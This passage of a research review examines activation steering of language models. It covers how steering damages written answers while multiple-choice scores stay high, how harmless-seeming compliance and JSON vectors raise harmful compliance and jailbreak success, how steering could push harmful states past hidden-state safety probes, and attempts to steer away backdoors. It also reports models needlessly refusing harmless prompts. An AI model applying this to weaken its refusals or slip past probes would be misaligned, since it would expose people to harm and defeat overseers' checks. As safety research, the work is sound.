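Tran and colleagues do not explain the fall. A software problem could have caused it, perhaps in the code that inserts corrections while the model writes. The four low scores are within 0.7 points of one another, even though activation addition moves every state by the same amount and BarrierSteer at α = 0.001 changes only flagged states. Such different corrections would be unlikely to damage mathematics equally. In BRT-Align's tests on gpt-oss-20b, four methods similarly lowered diversity by almost the same amount.

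A software problem that only appears when the model writes a longer answer could also leave MMLU unaffected. But it would have to be specific to Qwen2-1.5B, because the other three models were fine. The prompt template or the end-of-answer marker could be responsible.

Another possibility is that steering changes how the model writes its answers. Software normally scores GSM8K by extracting the final number from a written solution, so it can mark a correct solution wrong if the format is unusual. Safety reminders contain no mathematics, yet they raised the score by six points, which suggests this model's score is sensitive to wording.

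The damage could also be real. A small model may lose track of a calculation after a slight disturbance, or start repeating itself. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a related case, in which repetition made Qwen3.5-0.8B worse at mathematics and steering it with a strength that depended on its current state improved its results. Steering helped in that case, but the result shows that a small model's mathematics can depend heavily on whether it gets stuck in loops. ReFT-r1 also changed the hidden states but lost only two points, which is evidence against general fragility.

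A simple test would be to run the steering code with every correction set to zero. A score near 13% would suggest that the software caused the drop. If the score returned to 25%, the next step would be to read the steered solutions and check whether the reasoning had changed or only the format.

Stronger steering lowers the score further, whatever caused the first drop. BarrierSteer's GSM8K score on this model falls from 13.0% at α = 0.001 to 7.3% at α = 1.

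### What multiple-choice tests miss

A typical multiple-choice test compares the scores the model assigns to each option's letter and takes the highest-scoring letter as the answer. The model doesn't have to write anything beyond that letter, so a model that would refuse to discuss the question, or would write nonsense about it, can still get full marks.

Small errors also matter more in longer answers. Suppose steering has a 0.5% chance of spoiling each token, and one spoiled token ruins the answer. A one-token answer is unspoiled 99.5% of the time, but a 200-token solution only about 37% of the time. Real models can often recover from a bad token, so this example exaggerates the difference, but it shows why a multiple-choice score can stay high while written work gets worse.

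On Gemma-2-9B, directional ablation lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, by only half a point. But it roughly halved the score on IFEval, which tests whether written answers follow instructions, from 65.8% to 33.1%. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades written conversations out of 10, the score fell from 7.19 to 4.96. BarrierSteer kept the model's scores close to their unsteered levels on the written tests as well as the multiple-choice one, with 38.2% on GPQA Diamond (38.4% without steering), 64.9% on IFEval and 7.15 on MT-Bench.

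On Qwen2-1.5B, the variant of BarrierSteer that uses only the two most violated barriers causes damage that MMLU accuracy barely reflects. At α = 1, MMLU accuracy is 54.3%, close to the unsteered 55.7%, but the model refuses 74.3% of the harmless prompts and its GSM8K accuracy is 8.0%.

In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues also reported, in *Ghost Hunt*, that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to written answers. They used steering to try to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Backdoors are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger in the prompt activates.

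Their main result also shows that detecting a behaviour is different from steering it. They built a direction from six questions Anthropic had used to detect backdoored models, but steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single push removed the backdoor from every model in a family without breaking some of them. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger.

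Multiple-choice tests can also make a model look less knowledgeable than it is. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly in one experiment. When each question came with a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the level of guessing. Suppressing a single feature linked to refusal raised accuracy back to 93%. The model still had the knowledge, but its refusal mechanism interfered with choosing the right letter.

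BarrierSteer may score lower on MMLU at high α partly because it makes the model refuse more often. But refusals probably don't explain the whole drop, because the two-barrier variant made Qwen2-1.5B refuse about as often without lowering its MMLU score much.

### A filter that never fires

A filter that rarely acts has little effect on average scores, even if it badly damages the answers it changes. For example, if it acts on only 2% of a benchmark's questions and makes all of those answers wrong, a model with 70% accuracy loses 1.4 points.

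The measured side effects of steering depend on which benchmarks the researchers chose. CAST is a mild example, since it hardly changed exam scores but made models refuse many harmless prompts. AlphaSteer's lower exam scores, activation capping's good capability scores and the correlation between COAST's damage measure and accuracy also depend on this choice.

BarrierSteer's test of steering strength (α) allows a rough estimate of how often its trigger fires on exam questions. The trigger does not depend on α, which affects only the size of the correction. At α = 1, steering lowers Qwen2-1.5B's MMLU accuracy by 17.9 points, so the trigger must fire on at least 17.9% of the questions. If each correction turned the answer into a random guess, the trigger would have to fire on about 58%.

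If the barriers are comparable, the filter should fire on the same questions at α = 0.01, yet accuracy doesn't change. This is probably because the corrections are tiny, since BarrierSteer has no earlier step to cancel at the first token of an answer. The good MMLU score at low α is therefore evidence that the filter intervenes gently. The poor score at high α suggests that it isn't rare for the filter to intervene on harmless text.

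Researchers could settle this by reporting how often the trigger fires on each benchmark and separately scoring the answers that the filter changed. A long written task would be a better test than MMLU because it would let BarrierSteer cancel the model's steps at many tokens.

### Harmless vectors that weaken safety

Steering for one purpose can also make a model less safe. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, studied developers who use steering to make a model more useful, with no intention of weakening its safeguards. They tested two vectors on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B:

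- The compliance vector is meant to reduce needless refusals. They took 100 harmless instructions, paired each with the opening of a refusal and of a helpful answer, and extracted the main direction separating the two. They added this vector at nine layers.
- The JSON vector makes a model answer in JSON, a standard data format. They compared hidden states for 400 prompts with and without a request for JSON, and steered at one layer.

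On Gemma-7B, the compliance vector cut refusals of harmless prompts from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the share of answers in valid JSON from 69% to 81%.

The steering vectors also made the models answer more harmful requests. On 400 direct requests from HarmBench, the compliance vector raised the share that Llama-3-8B answered harmfully from 2% to 38.5%. The JSON vector raised Llama-2-7B's share from 0% to 11.5%, although it was unrelated to safety. An automated attack that repeatedly rewrites its prompts succeeded on Llama-2-7B 77% of the time without steering, 95% with the compliance vector and 89% with the JSON vector.

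The size of the effect varied between models. The table gives the share of harmful prompts from another dataset, SorryBench, that each model refused without an attack:

| Model | No steering | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 90% | 83% | 86% |
| Llama-3-8B | 86% | 30% | 83% |
| Gemma-7B | 90% | 68% | 85% |

These refusal rates also depend on the judge. A second classifier counted only 25% of the unsteered Llama-3-8B's answers as refusals, while the first counted 86%. Both vectors lowered refusals on all three models with both judges, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

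The compliance vector's strength may make the result look worse than it would be in careful use. Xiong and colleagues chose a strength of 1.3 by looking for good answers to harmless questions and a low refusal rate on harmful ones. A developer who wanted the model to keep refusing harmful questions would probably have chosen a lower strength. The JSON vector's strength was not chosen this way, so its effect on safety is harder to attribute to the choice of strength.

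### Would a trigger or a smaller push help?

Xiong and colleagues applied both vectors to every prompt. A trigger could limit the compliance vector to prompts that look harmless, so that the model still refuses openly harmful requests as before. But if the trigger mistook a disguised attack for a harmless prompt, it would make the model more likely to comply. This would be more dangerous than a safety filter missing the attack, which would leave the model's usual behavior unchanged.

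A trigger for the JSON vector would be harder to design. It would need to check both that the user wants JSON and that the request is not harmful, because users can also ask for JSON in harmful requests.

A smaller push would probably reduce the side effect, along with some of the benefit. But making the push as short as possible for its purpose isn't enough, as the JSON method shows. Its formula is

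h' = h + (z − uᵀh)u

where u is a steering direction of length 1 and z is the average component along u for prompts that request JSON. This is the shortest move that gives the state a component of z, much like LiSeCo's push to a boundary. Llama-2-7B still became less safe with this minimal change at a single layer, because the formula has no condition that protects refusals.

Hewitt's vector produced a different behaviour at each of four strengths. Weaker steering may therefore have a different side effect rather than a milder one, so developers need to test safety at the exact strength they plan to use.

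Changing the direction worked well in a small trial. Xiong and colleagues built a new vector from 50 harmless prompts paired with helpful answers and 50 harmful prompts paired with refusals. On Llama-3-8B, direct requests produced harmful answers 5% of the time with the new vector, compared with 36% with the compliance vector and 4% without steering. (These figures differ slightly from the main results.) The automated attack succeeded 76% of the time with the new vector, compared with 93% with the compliance vector and 73% without steering. The new vector still reduced refusals of harmless prompts, but only from 2% to 1%, so the trial provides little evidence of how much usefulness it can preserve.

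The side effect seems to begin early in the answer. Both vectors changed the token probabilities most at the first few tokens, when a model usually starts either to refuse or to help. Steering fewer tokens would therefore do little to reduce the side effect if those first tokens were still steered.

Xiong and colleagues also suggest that steering makes the model's hidden states for harmful prompts resemble those for harmless ones. In a two-dimensional plot of Llama-3-8B's hidden states, the compliance vector moved 60.8% of the harmful prompts to the harmless side, and the JSON vector moved 58.2%. But the compliance vector reduced this model's refusals far more than the JSON vector did, so crossing to the harmless side is a poor predictor of behaviour. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that such plots also distort distances.

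If the shift is real, it could interfere with safety filters that read hidden states. A probe trained on the unsteered model might classify a harmful state as safe after a compliance vector has moved it. Developers who use both would need to retrain the probe, or at least retest it, with the vector applied.

### Beyond single answers

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tests steering on a wider range of tasks, including following instructions, using tools, reasoning, and recognising danger over several turns. It measures whether steering produces the intended behaviour and whether the model can still complete the task. In its tests, existing methods often failed to produce the behaviour consistently and could substantially reduce task performance.

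Testing only the first turn of a tool-use task can make steering look better than prompting even when it does worse on the follow-up. In the first turn, the model has to decide whether to call a tool, ask for missing information, or decline because no suitable tool is available. On Qwen3-8B, steering along a principal component scored 42.0% on this decision, slightly above the 40.5% for an instruction in the prompt. But steering scored only 16.3% for successful follow-up, compared with 24.5% for prompting.

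Across the three models in the evaluation, prompting beat every steering method on instruction following and follow-up success. Cai and colleagues also found that improvements in reasoning on familiar types of problem did not consistently carry over to other types. A developer who wants a certain format or tone should therefore probably try a plain instruction first. This advice does not extend to safety, because attackers try to get around instructions, and safety reminders in the prompt protected Ministral-8B much less than BarrierSteer did.

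Steering can have side effects on larger models too. A-LQR affected the general knowledge of Qwen-2.5-32B, and CounterSteer affected the instruction following of gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model. Neither method uses a trigger that limits steering to dangerous states, so these results don't show how BarrierSteer or LiSeCo would affect models of that size. Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer on models with at most 9 billion parameters and do not consider it ready for production.

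Reasoning models may be especially sensitive to false alarms because they write long reasoning before answering. Suppose a filter wrongly fires on one token in 1,000. A 200-token answer would then get a needless correction about one time in five, while 10,000 tokens of reasoning would get about ten. Whether these corrections matter depends on how well the model can recover from each one, which a single-token test cannot measure.
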